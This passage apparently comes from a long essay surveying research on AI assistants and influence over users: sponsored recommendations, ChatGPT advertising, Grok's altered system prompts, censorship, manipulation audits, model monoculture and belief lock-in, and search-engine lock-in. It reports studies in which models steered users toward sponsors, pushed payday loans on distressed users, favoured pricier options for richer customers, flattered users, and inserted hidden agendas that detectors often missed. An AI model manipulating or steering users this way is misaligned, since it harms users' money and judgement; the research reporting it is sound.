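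Choosing a book is a low-stakes decision. When the researchers offered participants a dollar instead of their book, more than 60% in every group took the dollar. Salvi and colleagues note that participants who had been persuaded kept their books about as often as the others, and infer that the agent had created real interest. But many participants may not have cared much which book they got, and such people are easy to steer. People choosing a mortgage would care more, but they might also know less about mortgages than about books.

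Users may be able to counter sponsored recommendations by adding one sentence to their request. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models as assistants on a flight-booking site with sponsoring airlines. For a customer who wanted to get to Mumbai, the sponsored flight cost roughly twice as much as the alternative. Ten open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average, and two older OpenAI models did so 53.0% of the time. When the customer also asked the model to list every flight in a neutral comparison table and pick the cheapest acceptable one, these rates fell to 1.0% and zero, respectively.

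The table may have been the less important of the two parts of that request. Telling the models to pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule, without asking for a table, cut the rates to 2.4% and 6.5%. A traveller can easily state such a rule, but a reader choosing a novel has no equivalent. Nobody has yet tried the request on an agent like the one that sold books.

Maier and colleagues were more worried by another case. They told the models to promote three payday lenders, which make short-term, expensive loans, and had the user describe being in financial distress. The OpenAI models promoted the lenders in all 200 trials, and the open-weight models did so in 958 of 1,000. The researchers did not test the table request here, and they doubt that comparison would help, because a person in financial distress can't shop around.

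GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of the OpenAI models, also recommended the expensive flight more often to customers with more money. It did so in 10% to 15% of trials when the customer had $500, and in about 90% when the customer had $200,000. Raising the site's commission from 1% to 20% made little difference. A provider that wanted to charge each customer as much as she would accept might find that its model already tended to steer richer customers to more expensive options.

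### Advertising at the end of 2026

Advertising in ChatGPT is much tamer than the sales agent in the book experiment. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, once called the combination of ads and AI "unsettling", according to Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026). But OpenAI began testing ads in the United States on 9 February 2026, for adults on its free plan and its $8-a-month Go plan. By October, over 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and the ads were available in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

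EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes how ChatGPT selects and displays ads. One system searches the available ads using queries based on the conversation, and a language model reads the chat and suggests candidates. Filters remove ads that are irrelevant or break the rules. An auction then sets the placement and price, and another model writes a neutral introduction. The ad appears below the answer, which a separate system writes.

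OpenAI promises in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) that ads will never influence answers and that advertisers won't see users' conversations. It labels every ad and chooses which ones to show based on the current topic, past chats and the user's earlier responses to ads. Users can turn personalisation off, or avoid ads by paying for a higher plan or accepting fewer free messages a day.

Some of OpenAI's other promises are weaker. It said its answers would always remain independent, but it promised to keep ads away from health, mental health and politics only "during our test". The first test covered logged-in users, but by May American advertisers could also reach people who hadn't logged in, according to Digiday's *‘Expand thoughtfully’*. OpenAI has said it will always offer a plan without ads, but *ChatGPT Shows Ads* notes that the company left open the possibility of ads on other paid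 plans.

For now, advertisers have little power over OpenAI. At the end of August, ads were generating revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion, less than a dollar for each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users. OpenAI's total revenue in 2025 was $20 billion. If ad revenue reached that level, OpenAI would find it harder to refuse an advertiser's request to soften an answer about sugar or airlines.

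An outside study gives OpenAI's main promise some support. Ads appeared on 26% of commercial prompts, and only 3.63% of the advertisers were also cited in ChatGPT's answers, according to Search Engine Land. If companies could buy their way into answers, the overlap would probably be larger. A better test would compare what ChatGPT wrote about each company before and after it started advertising.

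Advertisers may also be able to bypass the provider. *Ads for Agents* (2026) examines ad-serving tools that connect to an assistant and insert advertisements into the results the model reads. OpenAI could still have to deal with these advertisements even if it keeps its own out of answers.

Google put ads in its AI search summaries on desktop in May 2025 and had extended them to eleven more countries by December, according to Maier and colleagues. In January 2026, Google said it had no current plans for ads in the Gemini app (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic has campaigned against ads in ChatGPT.

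### Keeping people talking

Under a flat subscription, a provider profits most from a customer who keeps paying but rarely writes, because every reply costs money to produce. Advertising changes this, since a longer conversation gives more chances to show an ad. OpenAI's *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026) announced that advertisers could pay per click, so part of OpenAI's income now depends on whether users click an ad after reading an answer. According to PPC Land, OpenAI says that it "does not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT" and puts users' trust ahead of revenue.

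A provider can make a model more ingratiating without meaning to, as OpenAI did when it trained GPT-4o on users' ratings. Users may not object. In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), 34 participants compared manipulative replies with neutral ones in eleven scenarios. They readily noticed false claims of authority, commercial agendas and intrusive questions. They often missed flattery and long-windedness, or took them for ordinary chatbot manners, and a few preferred the manipulative replies because they were comforting or entertaining. Manipulation is presumably harder to notice in daily life, where users have no neutral reply to compare.

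None of this is evidence that a large provider deliberately trains its assistant to prolong conversations. But a provider that watches only averages could miss the problem. *Unknown Unknowns* (Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr, 2026) cites research in which a model answered most people properly but subtly steered those who seemed vulnerable. OpenAI reported in March that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust, but such averages could stay steady even if a small group of users fared badly.

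### Owners and staff

The clearest political cases involve Grok. In February 2025, users found a line in its system prompt telling it to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive said an employee had added the line without asking, and the company removed it.

In May, Grok publicly answered unrelated questions on X, Musk's social network, with comments about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI attributed the replies to an unauthorised change but did not name the person who made it. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, instead describe the change as a deliberate attempt to promote Musk's politics. Musk's well-known views on South Africa make that plausible but do not prove that he ordered the change. xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts after the incident.

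Ball and Hackemann report that Musk also openly promised to "fix" Grok replies he disagreed with, on subjects such as left-wing violence and non-binary genders, and that Grok's tone soon shifted. In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic replies after xAI had told it to be more willing to make "politically incorrect" claims. People could find that instruction because xAI was by then publishing Grok's prompts. xAI apologised and said that an update had made Grok echo extremist posts by X users.

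These incidents show that one person with access to the prompt can change the politics of a public assistant overnight. The method is also clumsy, since Grok ended up praising Hitler, which presumably even an owner who wanted it to be less left-wing did not intend. All three incidents came to light because the changes were crude and Grok talks to people in public. A slight change to an assistant that people use in private would not be exposed in this way, so the number of known cases is a poor guide to how often providers make political changes.

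### Governments and a convenient point of control

Ball and Hackemann argue that concentration makes censorship easier. A government that wants to control what people read on the web has to deal with millions of sites, but if most people put their questions to three assistants instead, it needs to compel or persuade only three companies, which can change the answers for everyone within days. Ball and Hackemann add that a strict government with a large market could affect people elsewhere, because a provider might apply that government's rules to all users to avoid paying for separate versions.

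China has gone furthest in putting political pressure on providers. Since August 2023, its rules have required AI-generated content to reflect "socialist core values" and forbidden content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image. According to reports cited by Ball and Hackemann, the internet regulator expects each provider to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether its model's answers are safe. Providers also need a list of 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model must refuse, about half of them concerning political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

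Chinese companies filter training data for forbidden topics, train models to refuse questions about them, and check replies as they appear. Financial Times journalists watched the Chinese model Yi-large write an answer critical of President Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal. DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot avoid discussing the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre.

In China, the state's power to keep out services that don't comply matters more to its control over AI than the number of providers. Western assistants are unavailable there, and in 2023 the authorities blocked Hugging Face, a site where people download models and data. ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek all compete in China, and the rules bind all of them. Having few providers may save the regulator some work, but a state this powerful could probably control many more.

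Chinese censorship also affects foreign models, even when no one orders their providers to censor. Ball and Hackemann cite research finding that Western models censor their answers when people write to them in Simplified Chinese, because they were trained on text that the state had censored. More competition among Western providers wouldn't fix that if they all trained their models on the same text.

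The US government has much less power to command providers. Ball and Hackemann think the constitution would probably prevent it from ordering them to censor their models. It can still put pressure on them as a customer. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's standards of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Ball and Hackemann also describe pressure on companies to remove instructions about diversity, equity and inclusion. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about military uses of Claude, not its opinions, but other providers saw what could happen to a company that refused the government.

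The concentration argument is therefore probably stronger for the United States than for China. A government that has to bargain can do so more easily with three companies than with three hundred, especially if all three want its contracts. Courts can strike down a formal order, as one did when it lifted the government-wide ban on Claude, but they have more difficulty intervening when a provider quietly complies to avoid trouble. The constitutional right that protects providers from the government may also protect a provider that slants its own model.

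### Restraints

Fear for its reputation restrains a provider only if people find out what it has done and object. In the book experiments, Salvi and colleagues later told participants which titles had been sponsored and let them reconsider taking the dollar instead. The share keeping their book fell by only about five percentage points in the groups that an agent had tried to persuade. People may forgive being steered towards a book more easily than towards a political party, but the result suggests that exposure alone would not make many customers leave.

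Competition gives providers a reason to expose each other's commercial practices. Anthropic mocked ads in chatbots during the 2026 Super Bowl, and its commercials were better received than OpenAI's, according to Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT*. But Forrester also found that most consumers would tolerate ads in exchange for free access. Competition can also push providers toward advertising, since a provider with ad income can offer a better free product than one without it.

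Published rules, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution, give outsiders a standard to hold a provider to. Publishing Grok's prompts helped people trace the July replies to a particular line. But users can't confirm that their assistant is running the published prompt, and no document reveals everything training did to a model.

Outside audits can test behaviour directly and reveal patterns that no single user could discover from their own account. Lurie, Encarnación and colleagues created 91 simulated ChatGPT accounts and found that those representing people with lower incomes were more likely to see ads, according to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*.

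Hidden steering is harder to find. Srivastav and colleagues easily made two small open-weight models insert commercial, political and other agendas into their replies, then used other models to try to identify the manipulative replies. Without a description of the manipulation to look for, GPT-5.4 missed 27% of the manipulative replies and wrongly flagged 10% of the rest. At those rates, if 100 out of 10,000 real replies were manipulative, GPT-5.4 would catch 73 of them and wrongly flag 990 others, almost 14 false alarms for every manipulative reply it caught.

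An auditor can sometimes detect bias by comparing many replies instead of judging each one. She could ask about the same product a thousand times, changing only the brand, and see whether one brand did better on average. This would catch a steady preference for a sponsor, but it would probably miss steering that affected only a few vulnerable people or that depended on years of stored conversations no simulated account could imitate.

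Disclosure laws have a similar problem. The EU's AI Act bans manipulative AI and requires providers to disclose training information to the authorities, but Srivastav and colleagues warn that the ban is hard to enforce while nobody can reliably detect manipulation. A requirement to label paid recommendations would be easier to enforce, but in the book experiments, labels and a warning barely reduced the agent's influence, so a law requiring them could inform people without protecting them.

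Users can verify only a little of this themselves. They can see whether an ad is labelled and separate from the answer, but they can't tell whether an unlabelled answer is free of paid influence. They can also read the published rules and report replies that break them. For most other things, they have to trust auditors, regulators or the provider. Their best check is to ask a rival assistant the same question before an expensive purchase or a vote. Two assistants can share a slant, but it is less likely that someone paid both providers for the same answer.

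## How opinion could narrow without anyone intending it

Opinion could narrow if millions of people took their questions to models that gave much the same answers, even if no provider sold recommendations, gave in to a government or wanted to change anyone's mind. Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture, after the farming practice of planting a single variety of crop, which one disease can wipe out. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) with formalizing the idea. Each firm may benefit from adopting the same scoring rule, but the firms then make the same mistakes, and society can end up worse off than with less precise judges who err independently. A job applicant whom one careless manager turns down can apply elsewhere, but if every employer screens applicants with the same software, its mistake will count against her at all of them.

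Having few providers is therefore a different problem from having few viewpoints. If twenty providers each had 5% of the market, the concentration index would be 500, far below the regulators' threshold. But if all twenty had trained near-identical models, a user could try every one and get the same view of rent control. Breaking up a large provider wouldn't help users like this unless the new companies trained different models. Conversely, one provider could offer twenty models that gave different views, though it could also withdraw all but one.

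Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, measured how independent three providers' models are. He asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters in earlier research. If k forecasters make equally large errors and each pair's errors correlate at r, their average is as good as that of

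k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

independent forecasters. At a correlation of 0.77, three models are worth about 1.2 independent ones, and twenty are worth only 1.3. Twenty people whose errors correlate at 0.2 are worth about four.

The 0.77 correlation probably exaggerates how similarly the models reason, because when an event surprises everyone, all the forecasts miss in the same direction. Two forecasters who had never met would have perfectly correlated errors if both answered 50% to every question. The human figures also come from other research, so the comparison is rough.

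### The feedback loop

Similar models could make people's views more alike by repeating the same answers. Qiu and colleagues' Lock-in Hypothesis describes how a belief could also grow stronger without new evidence. Suppose many parents half-believe that sugar makes children hyperactive. They write this online and tell an assistant about it. The provider trains its next model on what people write and on which answers they like, so the model repeats the belief. A parent who was unsure takes the answer as a second opinion, becomes more confident and repeats it on a parents' forum, and the provider trains the following model on those posts.

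In the mathematical model, people also keep receiving noisy evidence of their own about an unknown number, and they combine it with the blend of beliefs that the AI broadcasts. Trust is a weight. Someone with a trust of 1 treats the AI's belief as being as reliable as its stated certainty implies, while someone with a trust of 0.1 discounts that certainty tenfold. The group is sure to settle on a false value if

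number of people × the AI's trust in each person × each person's trust in the AI > 1

The product measures how much of people's confidence returns to them after one trip round the loop. If it is 1 or less, the group eventually reaches the truth. If it is above 1, old evidence returns stronger each time and outweighs new evidence.

In a hypothetical example, 100 people estimate the share of burglaries that their local police solve. The true figure is 20%, but misleading reports put it at 30% for the first five rounds, and all later evidence is correct. If trust is 0.12 in both directions, the product is 100 × 0.12 × 0.12 = 1.44. In a simplified version with one pass through the feedback loop for each new piece of evidence, the first five rounds permanently keep about 84% of the weight, so the group settles at about 28.4%. If trust is 0.08, the product is 0.64, the influence of the early reports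 fades, and the group settles at 20%.

The condition determines whether the group will be wrong, but not how wrong. The formal model assumes that people's errors are independent. Among 100 people, such errors would largely cancel out, so the group's false belief would be very close to the truth. The error in the burglary example is large only because everyone received the same misleading reports. The loop is therefore most dangerous when a mistake is widespread before better evidence arrives.

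A billion users would not necessarily cause lock-in, although even a tiny amount of trust multiplied by a billion exceeds 1. Qiu and colleagues point out that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows. If the AI gave all its users together only the weight of one fully trusted person, lock-in would require users to give the AI's belief more than full weight. The model also leaves out fact-checking and anything an AI learns independently of people's opinions. A current assistant would probably correct the parent about sugar, because it has also learned from medical trials.

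### Simulated people and real users

Qiu and colleagues tested whether the loop worked with opinions expressed in words by having a small model, GPT-4.1-Nano, play both 100 people and the authority they consulted. The four topics came from a Reddit debating forum and included whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, the authority read everyone's beliefs and broadcast a combined statement, and the simulated people then updated their views. They ended up clustered near one extreme on every topic, even when they had started divided. But the same model played every part, with instructions to consult the authority, and the simulated people received no new evidence. The convergence may reflect GPT-4.1-Nano's own bias on these topics or its tendency to follow instructions.

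The evidence from real people comes from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 users and OpenAI's models on a free website over about a year. Qiu and colleagues extracted the concepts that came up in the conversations, selected those related to morality, politics or religion, and measured how varied they were in users' messages. This variety fell over time among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5-turbo. They suggest that variety can rise because people discover more uses for a model, but they could not explain why the two groups differed.

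They also checked what happened when the website switched to a newer version of a model, which had presumably learned from more recent human data. On their main measure, the trend in variety turned downwards after all three switches they could study, though one alternative measure pointed upwards after one of them. When they followed the heaviest users individually, all six measures suggested that new versions reduced variety, but only two results were statistically significant.

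This evidence is interesting, but it doesn't show that beliefs narrowed. A person can ask a chatbot about fewer moral topics without changing her mind about any of them. A new version may also have been better at some tasks and so attracted more people who wanted help with them. A better test would keep some users on an old version while giving others one trained on recent conversations, but only the providers could easily run it.

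Spiro looked for the second half of the loop, in which people absorb a model's errors. He took 179 Metaculus questions that were open when ChatGPT launched and compared the community's forecasts before and after the launch. The forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but no more than one would expect if people were just learning the truth. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one he estimated. It used the first forecasts after January 2023, when ChatGPT was only about two months old. Metaculus forecasters were also far more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to copy them.

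His evidence for the first half of the loop is a little better. Before ChatGPT, human forecasters were most biased on much the same subjects as the models were. The correlation was 0.87, though he could compare only five subject categories. The models may have learned these biases from people.

### What gets narrower

A language model learns to predict the next word, which favours common phrases and ideas over rare ones. Training on human ratings can narrow its answers further. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which this training roughly halved the variety of several models' answers and moved their distribution further from the range of human opinion.

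*The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) reviews evidence that models narrow language, perspective and reasoning. The evidence on language is the most direct. College application essays written by models vary less than human ones and sound more like those of affluent applicants. Writing styles have also become less varied on Reddit and in scientific papers, although models may not be the only cause.

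The review describes models that reproduce a group's average opinion and miss the disagreement within it. Ghosh and colleagues cite an example in which models simulating the views of 277 professional philosophers produced a consensus on questions that divide the profession. The argument about reasoning is more speculative. Sourati and colleagues worry that models trained to reason in explicit steps will discourage intuitive or associative thinking, but this effect is much harder to measure than a change in vocabulary.

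Narrow answers matter for the lock-in argument only if they narrow what people think. In one experiment that Ghosh and colleagues describe, people who brainstormed with ChatGPT had ideas more like one another's than people who used a different creativity tool. Each person's own ideas were about as varied as before, so nobody could have noticed the narrowing from their own list. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that conversations with an AI also made people's choices more alike across 30 tasks. Of the experts the researchers surveyed, 82.3% had expected otherwise.

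### How alike the models are

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) made the best-known measurement of similarity between providers' models in *Artificial Hivemind*. They gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. Software scored how similar the answers were in meaning. Different models' answers to the same request had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82, while answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. When asked to advertise a phone case, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used some of the same phrases.

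Any two answers about time will resemble each other more than an answer about time resembles one about oxygen, so comparing against answers to unrelated requests makes models look more alike than they are. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) instead used pairs of answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs still scored about 0.7 for similarity, and between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8. The original study's pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often. The models are therefore more alike than the shared request explains, but by much less than the original comparison suggests.

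It is also unclear whether people would give more varied answers. In Schaeffer and colleagues' test of fifteen models, 80.5% of the metaphors about time involved a river, but people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus. The researchers tried to collect human answers for comparison but did not use them because they suspected that AI had written most of them.

On questions with right answers, most of the similarity between models can disappear when the baseline for expected agreement changes. Two students who both get the easy questions right and the hard ones wrong will often agree without copying. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, allowed for question difficulty when they compared 72 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, and the agreement beyond that baseline shrank greatly or reversed. But this adjustment can also hide a real monoculture,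 because if every model has the same blind spot, the questions it affects look hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, they seemed independent, and their similarity became visible only once other companies' models were included.

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared models from five open-weight families released between 2024 and 2026 and found a mixed trend. Different models' answers became closer in overall meaning, with the distance between them falling by 10%. But that distance rose by 9.6% when the researchers matched the answers sentence by sentence, and the models' vocabularies and closing lines also diverged. Each model's answers became more repetitive on most measures. Most of the models were small, so the trend may not hold for the ones behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude.

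Models can use similar metaphors and still differ in their politics. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) cites a study that placed 96.3% of models in the libertarian-left quarter of a political questionnaire, but it also cites research suggesting that models reflect their creators' ideology, with Chinese models more favourable to centralised government and Western ones to liberal democracy. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) found that providers' models consistently give different weight to values such as fairness, loyalty and authority. Switching provider might therefore change the moral advice a person receives more than it changes the metaphors.

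### Six models and the same direction

Differences between models matter less if the models move people's opinions in the same direction. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) tested whether they do, with 4,088 Americans and six models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and DeepSeek. Each participant rated policy proposals on one of twelve topics, talked to a model and rated the proposals again. Three-quarters discussed their topic with the model, and the rest discussed travel. The models had no instructions to persuade anyone.

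About 44% of those who discussed the topic said the conversation had changed their views. The six models did not differ significantly overall in how they moved opinion. They differed on one topic, American emissions targets, but that difference was no longer significant after a correction for the number of topics tested. Participants did notice other differences between the models. For example, they found DeepSeek's model accurate and enjoyable, and rated GPT-5 lower than the others on most qualities.

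Hewitt and colleagues then compared the changes with those in earlier deliberative polls on the same 65 proposals. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens votes before and after reading balanced briefing material, discussing it in small groups and questioning experts with competing views. Proposals that gained support in those polls also tended to gain support among people who discussed them with models. The pattern did not appear among people who talked about travel, so discussing the proposals seems to have caused it.

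The result supports the worry that opinions will become more alike, since influences that push the same way can't cancel out and a user can't escape them by switching models. But it weakens the worry that this would be harmful, because the models moved people in roughly the direction that informed discussion does. Few people would want to prevent agreement that comes from everyone learning the same true facts.

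Neither conclusion is secure. Only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model, so the experiment could easily have missed moderate differences. More than half of the proposals were about how chatbots should behave, and a chatbot is an unusual source of advice on that subject. The models could also share an error on a topic that no deliberative poll has covered.

Opinions didn't narrow in the experiment, either. The spread of participants' views grew by about 0.1 points on a scale from 0 to 10, although this was not clearly more than in the travel group. In the deliberative polls, the spread had shrunk by 0.13 points and the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points. That gap barely changed after the conversations with models. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that the models flattered people more than a political opponent would have.

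### Several voices

One remedy is an assistant that gives more than one answer. Ghosh and colleagues propose an interface in which several characters, such as a sceptic, an optimist and a fact-checker, reply side by side and the user weighs their views. This might work well for a question such as whether to bring in rent control, where an ordinary chatbot's single polished reply can hide the disagreement.

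However, the same model usually plays all the characters, so they may share its blind spots. They could even make matters worse. Ghosh and colleagues cite an experiment in which a group of AI agents that agreed with one another pulled people towards the group's opinion. A user who sees four characters reach the same conclusion may think she has four pieces of evidence when she has only one. Using models from different providers would be better, though the forecasting results suggest it would help little on factual questions. It could help more on moral questions, where the providers' models differ.

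Experiments give some support for adding voices. In *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025), small groups discussed whether to use AI in health care, and a bot that joined them widened the range of arguments even when they knew it was an AI. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), 59% of people changed their opinion after talking to a chatbot that always disagreed with them, compared with 31% for a balanced one. That study had only 83 participants, and changing people's minds doesn't necessarily preserve a variety of views. Researchers have rarely tested assistants with several voices on real users over months, and people might soon learn to ignore the sceptical voice.

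Providers could also instruct their models to be less predictable. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to avoid clichés or to reject the metaphor most models would choose, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of classifiable answers. But the number of different ideas did not rise significantly, so the instructions spread the answers more evenly over much the same ideas.

### A different assistant for everyone

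Personalisation seems to solve the problem, because if each person's assistant learned only from her, no common adviser would draw everyone's opinions together. In the mathematical model, the number of people in the loop falls to one, so lock-in requires the product of the two trust weights to exceed 1. If both weights are 0.12, as in the burglary estimates, the product is 0.0144.

But an assistant that flatters its user may give her beliefs more weight than they deserve. If it gives them twice the proper weight, and she gives its replies a weight of 0.6, the product is 1.2 and she can lock in a false belief by herself. Qiu and colleagues therefore argue that personalisation merely replaces one large echo chamber with many small ones. A million people could each keep a different opinion while becoming steadily harder to persuade. That society would score well on a measure of variety, but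 it might still struggle to make collective decisions, such as agreeing on a budget.

Some evidence supports this objection. Ghosh and colleagues cite research in which flattering chatbots endorsed users' views almost 50% more often than other people did and left users more convinced that they were right. But fragmentation isn't inevitable. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025) found, in group chats with 711 Americans, that AI suggestions for messages can make people less likely to separate into groups by opinion. The effect of a personal assistant probably depends on whether it adapts only its explanations to the user or its conclusions as well. For example, it may need to explain inflation differently to a nurse and an economist, but it should give both the same inflation rate.

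*What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) argues for more single-purpose tools instead of a general assistant. A program that checks tax returns does not need to discuss marriage or immigration, and a tool that finds court judgments can show a lawyer the judgments instead of its opinion of them. With such tools, people would hear a model's views unasked on fewer subjects, even if the same few models ran inside them. The tools would make less difference to someone who wants advice on how to vote, because she would still ask a chatbot.

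## What earlier platform dependence shows

Assistants are too new for anyone to know how long people will stay with one provider. Search engines, social networks, phones and browsers have longer histories, and economists have studied why people stayed with them and what made them leave.

### The keyboard dispute

The modern debate began with *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), in which the economist Paul David argued that the QWERTY keyboard, which dates from the 1870s, became the standard largely by accident. Typists learned it because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought QWERTY machines because typists knew the layout. August Dvorak patented a supposedly faster keyboard in 1936, but hardly anyone switched, even though David cited US Navy experiments in which the extra speed repaid the cost of retraining within ten days. Economists call this path dependence, meaning that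 small early events can decide which of several outcomes a market settles on.

W. Brian Arthur set out the mathematics in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In his model, people arrive one at a time and choose between two products, A and B. Some prefer A and some prefer B, but each product also becomes more useful as more people adopt it. A person who prefers B will choose A anyway once

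A's lead in users > how much more she likes B ÷ the benefit each extra user adds

Suppose a customer likes product B $10 more than product A, and each extra user adds 50 cents to a product's value. She will still choose A if it leads by more than 20 users. Everyone like her will then choose A too, and its lead will keep growing. A few early customers who happened to like A could therefore lock the market into it permanently, even if B would eventually have served people better.

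Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed the history and the theory in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They found signs that Dvorak had been involved in the Navy experiments, which had poor controls. In a more careful 1956 government test, ten typists needed more than 25 days of training, at four hours a day, to regain their old QWERTY speed on Dvorak's keyboard. With further practice, they improved less than typists who had stayed with QWERTY.

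Liebowitz and Margolis argued on theoretical grounds that a much better product gives somebody a reason to pay for the switch. Backers of the Dvorak keyboard, for example, could have offered free retraining and shared the gains with employers. If the gains are too small to cover the cost of switching, staying with the old product isn't a mistake. They accepted that early events matter, but thought markets rarely stay with a product when a clearly better one is worth the cost of switching.

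This is a good reason to doubt that people would keep using a much worse assistant for decades. But the argument depends on users recognising the better product and on somebody profiting from moving them to it. An employer can time a typist, but it is much harder to tell that an assistant has been giving slightly slanted advice about immigration. A rival also can't easily charge for removing a slant nobody has noticed.

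### Paying people to use Bing

Google handles about 90% of the world's web searches, and anyone can switch to Microsoft's Bing in under a minute. To find out why so few do, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues recruited American desktop users and recorded their searches with a browser extension (*Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, 2026). The analysis covered 1,461 people, 96% of whom used Google at the start.

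Researchers asked one group which search engine they wanted as their default and showed them how to set it. Only 1.2% of Google users chose Bing. The question made users consider the choice, and the instructions removed the trouble of switching, so neither inattention nor the effort of switching can explain much of Google's lead by itself.

A second group was offered money, usually $10, to use Bing for two weeks. At $10, 58% of Google users switched. The researchers then asked everyone in the group to choose a search engine again, without payment, and 33% of those who had switched stayed with Bing. Two-thirds of the people who deliberately stayed said Bing was better than they had expected. Many Google users had apparently been avoiding Bing because they underestimated it.

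A third group was offered $10 to switch to Bing for two days, and nobody reminded them to switch back afterward. Among the 81% who accepted, Bing still had 46% of searches two months later. When those still using Bing were asked why, 38% said they preferred it, while 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or hadn't bothered. A default can therefore keep people using a product they don't prefer, but it can also introduce them to one they turn out to like.

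Quality mattered less than one might expect. For some people, the extension secretly reversed the order of Bing's results, putting the least relevant links on each page at the top. They rated Bing lower, but its share fell by only 3.4 percentage points, a drop that could be due to chance. The true drop could also have been as large as 9 points.

Allcott and colleagues estimated that switching search engines takes negligible effort but that 34% of users never pay attention to the choice. If everyone paid attention and judged both search engines correctly, Bing's share of desktop searches would rise from 11% to 24%. Google would keep the other three-quarters, so most of its lead over Bing reflects what people really prefer.

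The florist in the earlier example, who values her assistant at $300 a year, could make the same mistake about a rival. Suppose switching cost her nothing, but she thought the rival was worth $260 a year when it was really worth $340. She would lose $40 a year by staying, and her assistant's value to her could fall by $40 before she left. A free two-week trial of the rival might correct her mistake, but import tools wouldn't. Mistakes like this could be common with assistants, because someone who tried Gemini once in 2024 is judging it by a version that has since been replaced.

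The results may not fully generalize. The participants were regular survey-takers, and the experiment excluded phones, where changing a default can be harder. Bing works almost exactly like Google, whereas a new AI assistant lacks the old one's memories and style. Microsoft supplied some of the data, and three of the five researchers had worked for its research arm. But a fourth had been a litigation consultant for Google.

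### The case against Google

In August 2024 Amit Mehta, a federal judge in Washington, ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in search and in search text advertising, largely by paying to be the default search engine. According to the US Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026), these payments to browser makers, phone makers and carriers reached $26.3 billion in 2021, almost four times Google's other search costs combined. Apple asked in 2009 and 2012 to be free to choose another default and still receive a share of Google's revenue, but Google refused.

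In *United States v. Google LLC*, Mehta (2025) found that Google's contracts covered the places where Americans made about half their searches. Rivals therefore got fewer queries from which to learn what users wanted. But he also wrote that Google had the industry's best search engine and had earned much of its success.

Mehta's remedies apply for six years. Google may still pay to be the default, because Mehta feared that a ban would badly hurt the companies that depend on its money. But Google's contracts can't be exclusive or last more than a year. It must also give qualified competitors some of its search data and sell them search results, which they can use for up to 40% of their American queries in the first year and a declining share after that. Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser or offer users a choice of search engine.

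The experiment supports some of these decisions better than others. Allcott and colleagues estimate that choice screens for new Chrome users would raise Bing's share by only 1.3 percentage points, so Mehta probably gave up little by refusing them. Sharing data may not achieve much either. They estimate that having all of Google's data would raise the share of Bing searches that lead to a click from 23.5% to 24.8%, though they call this estimate speculative.

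Making Bing the default everywhere would raise its share much more, by 39 percentage points, but it would cost the average user the equivalent of $73 a year because many people would be stuck with a search engine they disliked. A better option would be to start everyone on Bing and show them a choice screen later. That would reduce Google's share by 15 points and leave users about as well off as before.

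### What the ruling means for assistants

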